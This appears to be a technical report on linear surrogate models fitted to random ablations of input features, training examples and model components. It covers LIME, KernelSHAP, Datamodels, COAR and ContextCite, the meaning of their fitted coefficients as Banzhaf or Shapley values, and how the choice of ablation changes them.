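# Linear surrogate models fitted to random ablations of features, training data and model components

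## Background: predicting what a model does when parts of it are removed

A linear surrogate is an additive formula that predicts how a machine-learning model's output changes when parts of what produced it are removed. Those parts can be words of the input, training examples, or pieces of the model itself. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain why trained models give the outputs they do, have arrived at much the same procedure for all three. They remove parts at random many times, record the model's output each time, and fit a linear regression to the results.

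Someone might want to know what a chatbot would have answered without two paragraphs of its source document, or whether an image classifier would still recognise a photograph if certain training images had been missing. Anyone with access to the model can test one given set of paragraphs or images directly, but this becomes impractical when nobody knows in advance which set matters. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) wanted to find the smallest set of training images whose absence makes a classifier get a given picture wrong, which by brute force would mean testing the subsets one after another.

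A collection of n parts has 2^n subsets, which is about a million for twenty parts and about 3 × 10^29 for a document of 98 sentences. Testing every subset becomes impractical at a smaller n when each trial means training a network from scratch. Ilyas and colleagues could train about 40,000 small image classifiers a day on a machine with eight A100 processors. At that rate, training one classifier on each subset of thirty images would take more than seventy years, and their training set had 50,000 images.

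### Terms

Papers on this subject use different terms, so this report uses a common set. A *unit* is an input feature, training example, model component or piece of context that can be removed. A *mask* is a vector with one entry per unit, 1 if the unit stays and 0 if it is removed. *Ablation* is the operation that stands in for removing a unit, such as deleting a sentence, retraining without an example or setting weights to zero.

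Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, point out that setting a component's weights to zero shifts the network's internal activations away from their usual range rather than removing the component from the network. A surrogate fitted to such runs predicts the effect of that shift.

The *model output* is the single number that the experimenter records for each mask. For classifiers this is often the *correct-class margin*: the logit of the correct class (its raw score, before conversion to a probability) minus the highest logit among the other classes. A positive margin means a correct classification. A *counterfactual* is the output the model gives when a stated set of units is missing. (Ilyas and colleagues use the word for the difference between that output and the intact one, which matters when reading their plots.)

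With these terms, a *linear surrogate* is a function of the mask z of the form

$$g(z) = b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n$$

with an intercept b and one fixed coefficient for each unit. Removing a set of units from the intact model lowers the predicted output by the sum of their coefficients. Once the coefficients are there, any of the 2^n predictions costs one addition, and the search that was hopeless by brute force becomes trivial on paper: the ten units whose joint removal lowers the prediction most are the ten with the largest coefficients. Whether the real model agrees is another matter.

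### The recipe

1. Choose a distribution over masks, that is, a rule for deciding at random which units stay.
2. Draw masks from it and run the model on each, with the units marked 0 ablated.
3. Record one number per run.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the recorded number from the mask.

As Ilyas and colleagues point out, fitting the surrogate is ordinary supervised learning in which each data point is a mask and its label is a model output. The experimenter can therefore hold back some of the runs and test the surrogate on masks that were not used to fit it.

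In a small invented example, a language model receives three sentences of context: (1) the bridge opened in 1932; (2) it is 410 metres long; (3) the river floods in most springs. Asked when the bridge opened and how long it is, the model gives both figures correctly. The units are the three sentences, ablation means deleting a sentence, and the output is the log-odds of that same answer, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the model gives it. The table below shows the results of four runs.

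| Mask | Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | all three | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 1 0 0 | opening year | 0.018 | −4.0 |
| 0 1 0 | length | 0.047 | −3.0 |
| 0 0 1 | floods | 0.00015 | −8.8 |

Each row is an equation in b, w₁, w₂ and w₃. The last three rows add to 3b + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = −15.8, and the first row is b + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 2.2. Subtracting gives b = −9, and then w₁ = 5, w₂ = 6 and w₃ = 0.2. The sentence about floods has little effect on the prediction, as expected. For the mask 0 1 1, which is not in the table, the surrogate predicts −9 + 6 + 0.2 = −2.8, a probability of about 0.06.

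The fit here is perfect, but that is not evidence that the surrogate predicts well, because four numbers can always satisfy four equations of this kind. Testing the surrogate requires a fifth run, on a mask that the regression has not used, and it could well fail. For example, if sentence 3 had repeated the opening year, deleting either mention would have little effect and deleting both would have a large one, which no fixed pair of coefficients can reproduce. Such an effect is an *interaction*, the part of the joint effect of several units that is not the sum of the effects of smaller groups of them.

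In a real example from *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the language model Llama-3-8B gave an answer about the weather in Antarctica using a context of 98 sentences. Most of the answer depended on two of them. Over random masks, the outputs fell into four clusters according to which of the two were present, and deleting both lowered the output by about the sum of the drops from deleting each alone. With 98 coefficients and only 32 masks, the regression had fewer equations than unknowns, so *ContextCite* fitted it with LASSO. This form of least squares penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to exactly zero.

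### Five versions of it

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the oldest of the five methods that recur in this subject. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to explain single predictions of any classifier. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which changes LIME's weighting of the masks so that the coefficients become *Shapley values*. A unit's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to a set of other units, with every set size weighted equally.

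Earlier work fitted linear surrogate models to random ablations of input features. Datamodels applied the same approach to training examples, COAR (component attribution via regression, by Shah and colleagues) to components inside the network, and ContextCite to the text in a language model's prompt. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT produced all three.

In the table, a forward pass is one evaluation of an already trained model, and the *ablation fraction* is always the share of units removed in each mask. Ilyas and colleagues use α for the share kept, while Shah and colleagues use α for the share removed.

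| Method | Unit | Ablation | Output | Mask distribution | Regression | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues | Word, or super-pixel (a patch of similar pixels) | Dropping the word; greying out the patch | Class probability | Random number of units kept, then a random choice of which | Weighted towards masks near the intact input; LASSO picks K units, least squares sets their coefficients | One forward pass |
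| KernelSHAP (2017), Lundberg and Lee | Input feature | Averaging over values of the missing features, or substituting a reference value | The model's prediction | Shapley kernel: mostly very few or very many units kept | Weighted least squares, exact at the full and the empty mask | One forward pass with a single reference value, more when averaging |
| Datamodels (2022), Ilyas and colleagues | Training example | Retraining without it | Correct-class margin | Random subsets of fixed size; 50% removed for the main CIFAR-10 results, also 25%, 80% and 90% | LASSO | One training run: 17 seconds on an A100 for CIFAR-10 |
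| COAR (2024), Shah and colleagues | Convolution filter, or row of a weight matrix | Setting its weights to zero | Correct-class margin | Random subsets of fixed size, 5% or 10% removed | Ordinary least squares | One forward pass |
| ContextCite (2024), Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Sentence of context | Deleting its tokens | Log-odds of the original response | Every subset equally likely | LASSO | One forward pass |

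The total computation depends on the number of runs as well as the time each run takes. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 masks to explain a prediction of a random forest, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network from Google, took about ten minutes. Shah and colleagues ran between 50,000 and 200,000 masks on networks with between 2,306 and 82,944 components. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks with half the data missing, which would take the eight processors about a week at their daily rate. They used the same networks for every test image.

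LIME and KernelSHAP are more similar than they look in the table. The documentation for one software implementation, Captum's *KernelShap*, describes KernelSHAP as LIME with a particular loss, weighting and penalty. To draw a mask over n units, the software chooses how many to keep, k, with probability proportional to 1/(k(n−k)), then picks k units at random. With ten units, it is almost three times as likely to keep exactly one as exactly five.

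### Where it comes from

Engineers were fitting cheap approximations to expensive computations long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) proposed running an expensive simulation on a limited number of chosen inputs and fitting a cheaper predictor to the outputs. Some users also needed a predictor because they could not run the simulation again, either because a licence had expired or because the supercomputer was overbooked, according to *Chapter 1 Historical Perspective*, from an online book on the subject. These predictors became known as "surrogates" or "emulators". Ilyas and colleagues cite this tradition as their starting point and replace the simulation with the training of a neural network. Their surrogate is cruder than that of Sacks and colleagues, who treated the output as a realisation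 of a random process and so could also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

The link between regression and Shapley values comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and each coalition earns a payoff. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for Shapley explanations, credits the least-squares form of the Shapley value to Charnes, Golany and colleagues (1988), in *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form*, as well as to Lundberg and Lee. With units as players and f(z), the model output under mask z, as the payoff, the problem is to minimise

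$$\sum_{0<|z|<n} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}\,\bigl(g(z)-f(z)\bigr)^2$$

over the intercept and coefficients of g, where |z| is the number of units kept. The surrogate must also match the model exactly when all units are present and when none are. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) sets the problem out in this constrained form. The two constraints are there because the weight becomes infinite at those two masks, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. The coefficients that solve the problem over all masks are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found the earlier result only while preparing their manuscript, and acknowledge it in a footnote.

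*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020), a more direct precursor to datamodels, set out to measure how much each training example raises a network's accuracy on each test example. The obvious measure is the *leave-one-out effect*, the change in output when one unit is removed and all the others stay. Training is noisy, so each removal must be repeated. With n training examples, reducing the standard deviation of the estimates to σ takes on the order of n/σ² training runs, which is about five million for 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1.

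To avoid this, they trained each network on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they then subtracted the average accuracy of the networks trained without it from that of the networks trained with it. Every network contributes to the estimate for every example, so the number of runs needed falls to the order of 1/σ², with no factor of n. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. This method measures a slightly different quantity, the effect of an example when a random part of the other data is also missing.

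That procedure is implicitly a regression. Ilyas and colleagues prove that when each network is trained on a random half of the data, the differences of averages match, up to rescaling and as the number of networks grows, the coefficients of an ordinary least-squares fit to whether the network was right. Their investigation began with 5,000 trained models that Feldman and Zhang had given them.

### Neighbouring methods, and the case for treating them together

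Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time from an otherwise intact model. It needs one run per unit, or several if the runs are noisy, and never observes the effect of removing units together. Fitting a linear surrogate involves removing many units at a time and using regression to separate their effects. Gradient methods need only one or a few passes through the model because they measure its response to very small changes and extrapolate, whereas the surrogate is fitted to the results of actual ablations.

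Separate research communities, each with its own terminology, study how to attribute a model's outputs to input features, training data and model components. In the position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that all three communities use the same techniques, namely perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. They classify LIME, datamodels and COAR together as linear approximation. They hope that each community can use the others' solutions to common problems, such as the amount of computation required.

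The argument about technique is convincing, though the rows of the classification are less distinct than they look. The classification puts SHAP under perturbation, with the other game-theoretic methods, while an earlier paper it builds on, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), treats KernelSHAP as fitting a linear model to masked inputs, just like LIME. Both descriptions are correct, since the first is based on the quantity the method estimates and the second on how it computes that quantity.

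Results also do not necessarily transfer between these methods, even though they share a technique. A datamodel describes the range of networks that a training procedure might produce, including variation from random initialisation, so two training runs with the same mask can give different outputs. The other four methods each describe a single trained model with fixed weights.

The procedure also doesn't guarantee that a sum of fixed coefficients will be accurate for a neural network. Ilyas and colleagues concede that they have very little justification for expecting it to be, and Shah and colleagues call their own linear model evidently misspecified, even though both groups report good predictions. Experiments therefore have to establish whether the fitted sum predicts only random removals like those in the fit or also the deliberate ones that people care about, how many runs that takes,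 and what the coefficients fail to capture when units act jointly.

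## What a fitted coefficient estimates

Least squares produces a coefficient for every unit, even when the model is far from additive. The coefficients still have an exact meaning, but that meaning depends on the rule for drawing masks as well as on the model.

### Least squares as a projection

Suppose the experimenter has unlimited masks. Write f(z) for the model output under mask z, and 𝔼 for an average over masks drawn by the chosen rule. If two runs with the same mask can give different outputs, as with training runs, f(z) stands for their average, and the noise around it cancels in the limit. Least squares then minimises

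$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(z)-b-w_1z_1-\dots-w_nz_n)^2\bigr].$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to b and each w_i to zero gives n + 1 conditions on the residual r(z) = f(z) − g(z):

$$\mathbb{E}[r(z)]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[r(z)\,z_i]=0\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The surrogate's errors average to zero over all masks, and also over the masks that keep any given unit, though it may be wrong on every individual mask. It is the projection of f onto the linear functions, meaning the linear function closest to f when distance is measured by the average squared difference over masks.

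When f is linear, the closest linear function is f, and any rule that varies the units enough recovers the same coefficients. When units interact, changing the rule changes the distance and usually the closest linear function. Two people who explain the same model prediction with different mask distributions can therefore get different coefficients even if neither made a mistake.

Projection is also additive, so the coefficients for the sum of two outputs are the sums of their separate coefficients. A penalty such as LASSO's moves the fitted coefficients away from the projection, usually towards zero, so the results below apply to LASSO fits only as the penalty becomes negligible.

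### Independent masks

The simplest rule keeps each unit independently with probability p, so that the expected ablation fraction is 1 − p. Subtracting p times the first condition from the second gives 𝔼[r(z)(z_i − p)] = 0. Independence makes z_i − p average to zero against the intercept and against every other unit, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z)(z_i-p)] = w_i\,p(1-p).$$

The left-hand side splits into masks with unit i, which have probability p and carry the factor 1 − p, and masks without it, which have probability 1 − p and carry the factor −p. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives

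$$w_i=\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_i=0].$$

The coefficient is the mean output with the unit present minus the mean output with it absent. This holds for any f, even a highly nonlinear one. With enough masks, one could subtract the two averages instead of fitting a regression. The regression does better when there are few masks and f is close to linear, because it corrects for chance differences in which other units were present.

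The same quantity is an average of the unit's effect over everything that might accompany it. If f(S) is the output with exactly the units in S present,

$$w_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values as one family

Suppose each unit i has its own probability p_i of being kept, and let F(p_1, …, p_n) be the average output. F equals p_i times the mean output with unit i plus (1 − p_i) times the mean output without it. Neither mean depends on p_i, so the derivative of F with respect to p_i is the difference between them. The coefficient is therefore the rate at which the average output changes as p_i increases, evaluated where all the probabilities equal p.

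As p approaches 1, the other units are almost always all present, and the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out effect. At p = 1/2, every subset of the other units is equally likely, so the coefficient is the *Banzhaf value*, a second measure from cooperative game theory. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset, while the Shapley value gives equal total weight to every subset size. ContextCite draws every subset of sentences with equal probability, so it estimates Banzhaf values, apart from the effect of its LASSO penalty.

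The Shapley value is the average of the slope over all p from 0 to 1. A set S of s other units enters the slope with weight p^s(1 − p)^(n−1−s), and

$$\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-1-s}\,dp=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{s}}.$$

There are $\binom{n-1}{s}$ such sets, so each size from 0 to n − 1 gets total weight 1/n, as the definition of the Shapley value requires. Guillermo Owen published this result in 1972, and game theorists call F the multilinear extension of the game.

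Suppose each unit is kept independently with probability p, and an output is 1 if all three of its units are present and 0 otherwise, like an answer that needs three separate facts. When one unit is present, the average output is p², the probability that the other two are also present. When that unit is absent, the output is 0, so each coefficient is p². If the output is instead 1 when any of the three units is present, like a fact that a document states three times, adding a unit changes the output only when the other two are missing, so each coefficient is (1 − p)².

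| Quantity, per unit | All three needed | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect (p → 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value (p = 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value (average over p) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Effect of adding the unit to nothing (p → 0) | 0 | 1 |

Removing all three units lowers the output by 1 in both cases. The leave-one-out effects sum to 3 in one case and 0 in the other. The Banzhaf values sum to 3/4 in both cases, and only the Shapley values sum to 1 in both. But neither the Shapley values nor the Banzhaf values differ between the two models, so a reader can't use them to tell whether deleting a single unit would eliminate the output or leave it unchanged.

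The fitted surrogate also predicts the output for individual masks poorly. When all three units are needed and p = 1/2, the average output is 1/8, so the intercept is 1/8 − 3 × 1/4 × 1/2 = −1/4. The surrogate predicts 1/2 for the intact input, whose true output is 1, and −1/4 for the empty input, whose true output is 0.

The more units interact, the closer p must be to 1 for a coefficient to resemble a leave-one-out effect. If an output needs k units together, each unit's coefficient is p^(k−1). At p = 0.95, that is 0.90 for three units but only 0.08 for fifty. The smallest network to which Shah and colleagues applied COAR has 2,306 components, so ablating 5% of them removes about 115 at once. A later section covers what happens in practice as the ablation fraction varies.

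### The Shapley kernel

KernelSHAP averages over p with a single regression. It gives a mask that keeps s of the n units the Shapley kernel weight $(n-1)/\bigl(\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)\bigr)$ and requires the fit to be exact at the full and empty masks. The intercept is therefore the output with no units, and the coefficients must sum to the total effect, f(all units) − f(no units) (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021, *FastSHAP*).

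It is possible to see why this works by comparing two units. Take any mask distribution that treats all units alike, in the sense that a mask's probability or weight depends only on how many units it keeps. Subtracting the least-squares condition for unit j from the one for unit i cancels the intercept and all the other units, and leaves

$$w_i-w_j=\mathbb{E}[f\mid i\text{ present},\,j\text{ absent}]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid j\text{ present},\,i\text{ absent}].$$

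The gap between two coefficients is the average effect of swapping one unit for the other. Under the Shapley kernel, a swap made alongside a given set of t other units gets weight $1/\bigl(n\binom{n-2}{t}\bigr)$. There are $\binom{n-2}{t}$ such sets, so every set size counts equally. Subtracting the definitions of two Shapley values gives the same average. The kernel therefore makes all the gaps between coefficients match those between Shapley values, and the constraint sets the coefficients' overall level.

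In the example that needs all three units, the six masks other than the full and empty ones all have output 0 and, with n = 3, the same weight of 1/3. The units are interchangeable and their coefficients must sum to 1, so each coefficient is 1/3. The surrogate is exact for the full and empty masks, but it predicts 1/3 or 2/3 instead of 0 for the other six.

The factor s(n − s) in the kernel is necessary to recover Shapley values. An unweighted regression doesn't recover them, even if the number of units to keep is drawn uniformly so that all sizes are equally likely. A mask entry that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and least squares gives more influence to masks where the entries vary more. For large n, the coefficient is the average of the slopes over p with weight 6p(1 − p). For an output that needs three units, this gives 0.3 instead of the Shapley value of 1/3. Dividing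 by s(n − s) cancels the extra weight.

### What LIME's defaults estimate

LIME's masks and weights differ between data types, and Damien Garreau and several co-authors worked out what the fit converges to for each type. They analyzed the public software without its optional step of selecting a few units beforehand. That version uses ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the loss.

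For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe a rule that keeps each super-pixel with probability 1/2 and by default fills the others with their mean colour. For text, according to Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the software draws the number of distinct words to delete uniformly from 1 to n, picks that many at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. Both versions weight a mask by

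$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where t is the share of units removed, 1 − √(1 − t) is the cosine distance between the mask and the all-ones mask, and ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. With that bandwidth a mask that removes 10% of the units has weight 0.98, one that removes half has 0.50, and one that removes 90% has 0.02.

The version of LIME for tabular data instead cuts the range of each feature into bins, four by default, that hold equal shares of the data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). For each artificial example, it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from inside that bin. The mask entry is 1 if that bin contains the original value. A "kept" feature therefore stays in its bin but its value is redrawn, and two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation up to sampling noise. The weight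 of each example is exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features that landed in a different bin.

All three papers prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of masks grows, and give formulas for those values. They drop the ridge penalty to do so. At the default λ = 1 this costs little, since the squared-error term grows with the number of masks, 1,000 for images and 5,000 for text and tables, while there are at most about a hundred units. The formulas are long, but they simplify when the bandwidth is so large that all masks count equally. For images the coefficient becomes

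$$w_j=2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr).$$

𝔼[f] lies midway between the mean with the super-pixel and the mean without it, so this limit is the difference between those two conditional means at p = 1/2, which is the Banzhaf value. For tables, the limit is the same difference at p = 1/B, where B is the number of bins. For long texts, it is the average of the slopes over p, weighted by 6p(1 − p).

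| Version | Unit | Chance that a unit stays | Wide-kernel limit of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Super-pixel | 1/2, independently | Slope at p = 1/2 |
| Text | Distinct word | Varies from mask to mask; the number removed is uniform | Slopes averaged with weight 6p(1 − p), for long texts |
| Tables | A feature's being in its original bin | 1/4 with four bins, independently | Slope at p = 1/4 |

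With these defaults, LIME is far from the leave-one-out end of the family, although the word "local" in its name suggests that it is close. An image with 100 super-pixels almost never yields a mask that removes fewer than 30 of them, and a kernel can only put weight on masks that the sampler draws. At the default bandwidth, the kernel has roughly the same effect on such an image as raising p from 0.50 to 0.51. For a table, the weight multiplies the odds of a changed bin by e^(−1/(2ν²)) for each feature separately, so the weighted masks are still independent across features, with a higher p. The default ν grows with the square root of the number of features, so for ten features p moves only from 0.25 to about 0.26.

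Simple models with known workings offer a check on this. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a fixed shape are bright. If the shape lies inside one super-pixel, that super-pixel gets coefficient 1 and the rest get 0. If it spreads over k super-pixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(k−1), so about 1/4 when there are three. Simulations on handwritten digits, with removed super-pixels painted black, matched this. The coefficient halves even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second super-pixel. Someone comparing coefficients between two images could therefore mistake a difference in how an object was segmented for a difference in how much it mattered.

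For text, Mardaoui and Garreau analyzed a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". In a long review with all three words and a wide kernel, the limiting coefficients are about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others. Their runs at the default bandwidth, on a review with 35 distinct words, likewise gave "food" the largest coefficient and irrelevant words coefficients near 0. These coefficients describe the rule fairly well, but the leave-one-out effects are all 0, because the output stays at 1 when any one of the three words is deleted from the review.

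When the model is linear in the pixels, each super-pixel's LIME coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement, at any bandwidth. For smoother non-linear networks, Garreau and Mardaoui found a link between LIME and *integrated gradients*, which averages the model's gradient along a straight line from the replacement image to the original and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. They compared the top five super-pixels from each method by dividing the size of the overlap by the size of the union. Agreement was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, but only 0.35 for the much larger InceptionV3 on larger photographs, where a random choice would score 0.05.

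### Coefficients that vanish or change sign

A unit can have a coefficient of zero even when it strongly affects the output. Suppose an output is 1 when exactly one of two units is present, and 0 when both or neither are. Adding a unit raises the output by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present. Its coefficient is therefore (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the other unit is present. This is positive when p is below 1/2 and negative when p is above 1/2. At p = 1/2 it is zero, even though removing either unit from the intact input changes the output from 0 to 1.

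The bandwidth in LIME sets how much weight heavily ablated masks get relative to lightly ablated ones, so changing it can have the same effect. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient of the word "came" in one document was negative when the bandwidth ν was near 0.1 and positive when it was above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose ν and consider the default of 0.25 unsatisfactory. Garreau and von Luxburg observed similar reversals for a kernel regression on data about wine and recommended large bandwidths, where the coefficients stop changing. However, coefficients fitted with a large bandwidth describe the model's behavior on heavily altered inputs.

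A coefficient can also vanish when the model is linear and has no interactions. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studies a variant of LIME for tables that weights each artificial example by its actual distance from the original rather than by the number of changed bins. The paper proves that each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope in that feature, so features that the model ignores get 0. But the constant of proportionality depends on the feature and the bandwidth, and it can be 0. One example uses the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight further features that the model ignores. At bandwidth ν = 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally, and at ν = 0.53 the second coefficient vanished.

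Binning causes this, because a binned surrogate can only compare the average output when a feature is inside its original bin with the average when it is outside. At the critical bandwidth, the weighted mean of x₂ is the same inside and outside the bin, so the comparison shows no effect of x₂. The default weights prevent this by giving every value inside a bin the same weight. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with these weights, the coefficient for a linear model does not depend on the bandwidth. The number of bins can still make the coefficient vanish. In their ten-feature example, with training data spread evenly between −10 and 10 and an input near the centre, four bins gave clearly nonzero coefficients. With five bins, the input fell in the middle bin, whose mean matched the mean of the other four, and all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero.

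The same paper states that all coefficients tend to zero as the bandwidth ν does. Given the result for linear models, this cannot be true of unpenalised least squares, but users of the software would see it because of the ridge penalty, λ. With ten features and four bins each, only about one artificial example in a million matches the original in every bin, so a run of 5,000 will probably contain none. As ν shrinks, the weights of examples that don't match go to zero while λ stays at 1, so the penalty pushes the coefficients to zero. Very small coefficients under a narrow kernel may therefore reflect the penalty rather than the model.

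### Masks of one fixed size

Datamodels and COAR each remove a fixed number of units in every mask. Keeping one unit therefore makes the others slightly more likely to be removed, and this dependence changes what the regression can determine.

For such masks, Ilyas and colleagues showed that Feldman and Zhang's differences of averages match least-squares coefficients up to rescaling (the influence lemma).

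The swap formula explains why. Write d_i for the difference of averages for unit i, and let every mask keep k of the n units, so that p = k/n. Both d_i − d_j and w_i − w_j are proportional to 𝔼[f(z)(z_i − z_j)]. The first divides it by p(1 − p) and the second by the probability that i is present and j absent, which is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). Hence

$$d_i-d_j=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(w_i-w_j).$$

The factor is 1.00002 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. By this argument, the relation holds for any fixed size and any output, including the correct-class margin.

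The equation relates only gaps between units because the coefficients have no definite overall level. If every mask keeps k units, then z₁ + … + z_n = k in every run. Adding a constant c to every coefficient and subtracting ck from the intercept therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data can determine c. The differences of averages d_i do have a definite level, but only because they sum to zero across units when computed over the full set of masks. Each d_i measures the value of having unit i in place of an average other unit.

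In an invented example, an output is exactly 3z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄, and every mask keeps two of the four units. The three surrogates below all fit the six possible masks without error, so a perfect fit does not determine the coefficients.

| Surrogate | Intercept | w₁ | w₂, w₃, w₄ | Prediction for the intact input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
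| Smallest sum of squares | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

A weak LASSO penalty selects the middle row, because the sum of absolute values is smallest when the median coefficient is zero. A weak ridge penalty selects the last row, where the mean coefficient is zero, provided that it does not penalize the intercept. Unit 2 appears helpful, irrelevant or harmful depending on the row, although the runs are the same. In every row, the coefficient of unit 1 differs from each of the others by 2.

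With fixed-size masks, the ranking of coefficients and the gaps between them are therefore reliable within sampling error, but their signs and absolute sizes depend on a convention. For training data, the LASSO convention is sensible if most examples have no effect on a given prediction, because the median effect is then zero. It is misleading if every example helps a little, as might happen when more data of any sort improves the network. The regression then puts the shared benefit into the intercept, and an example that helps less than the median gets a negative coefficient. Predictions for masks of the size used in the fit are unaffected, but predictions about removing r units from the intact set are off by r times the shift. With a shared benefit of 0.001 per image, the predicted effect of removing 200 images would be 0.2 too small.

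Varying the number of units removed determines the level of the coefficients, since the sum of the mask entries is then no longer constant. Independent draws vary this number, but they determine the level only weakly when n is large. With 50,000 units and p = 1/2, the number kept has a standard deviation of about 112, or 0.2% of the total, so the level is estimated from small variations in size. Alternatively, KernelSHAP constrains the coefficients to add up to the total effect, which fixes the level exactly but requires two further runs, one with every unit present and one with none. Jethani and colleagues correct approximate Shapley values in the same way after estimating them. They compute how far the estimates fall short of the total effect and add an equal share of the shortfall to each unit's estimate. They prove that this shift never moves the estimates further from the true values.

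## What counts as removing a unit, and which output to record

A mask specifies which units to remove, but not what replaces them or which output to record. Both choices change the surrogate's coefficients, even when the masks come from the same distribution. The surrogate predicts the effect of the type of ablation used to produce its data, which may differ from the one a reader has in mind.

### Leaving a unit out

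Retraining comes closest to the everyday sense of removal, because the network is never trained on the missing images. When Ilyas and colleagues explain the prediction for a training image, they fit the surrogate only to networks trained without that image. Retraining on fewer images also reduces the number of weight updates. Their CIFAR-10 networks make 24 passes over the data, so a network with half the images gets about half as many updates, and accuracy falls from 93.0% to 89.6%. The coefficients therefore describe how an image affects these slightly weaker networks.

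Language models accept texts of different lengths, so ContextCite can delete a sentence's tokens without replacing them. This can change the meaning of the remaining sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and he sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the second statement makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. The recorded output then reflects both the loss of one fact and the distortion of another, and the two effects can't be separated. Deletion also doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so a sentence that states a fact outright can get a coefficient near zero if the model had already learned that fact.

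An alternative to deletion is to block attention, the step in which a language model draws on earlier tokens to process the current one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) leaves the text as it is but stops the model from attending to the removed tokens in any layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, whereas deletion moves later tokens forward. Neither method solves the problem with "he", because both make the sentence about Charlie unavailable to the model.

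### Putting something in its place

An image classifier requires a value for every pixel, and a model for tabular data requires a number in every column, so removing an input means replacing it. The simplest replacement is a fixed value such as zero, grey or the average. The coefficient then measures the effect of changing the input to that value. When the model is linear in the pixels, LIME's coefficient for a super-pixel depends on the difference between each pixel and its replacement, as the previous section explained. A black patch replaced by black therefore gets a coefficient of zero, even if the model relies heavily on that part of the image.

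Another approach is to fill the gap with values from the data and average the model's output over many such fills. There are two ways to draw the values. Write x* for the input, S for the set of features kept and X for a random example from the data. *Marginal* replacement draws the missing features without regard to the ones kept:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x^*_S,\,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr].$$

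*Conditional* replacement draws them only from cases that agree with the input on the features kept:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x^*_S,\,X_{\text{rest}})\,\big|\,X_S=x^*_S\bigr].$$

The conditional and marginal averages are equal if the features are independent. According to *shapr*, Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional average, but KernelSHAP, the procedure they proposed, estimates the marginal one.

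In an invented example, two temperature sensors sit on the same machine. Their readings are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The model outputs the reading of sensor 1 and ignores sensor 2. Both sensors currently read 1. Sensor 1 averages 0 overall but 0.8 when sensor 2 reads 1, so the two kinds of replacement give different outputs when only sensor 2 remains.

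| Sensors kept | Output, marginal replacement | Output, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
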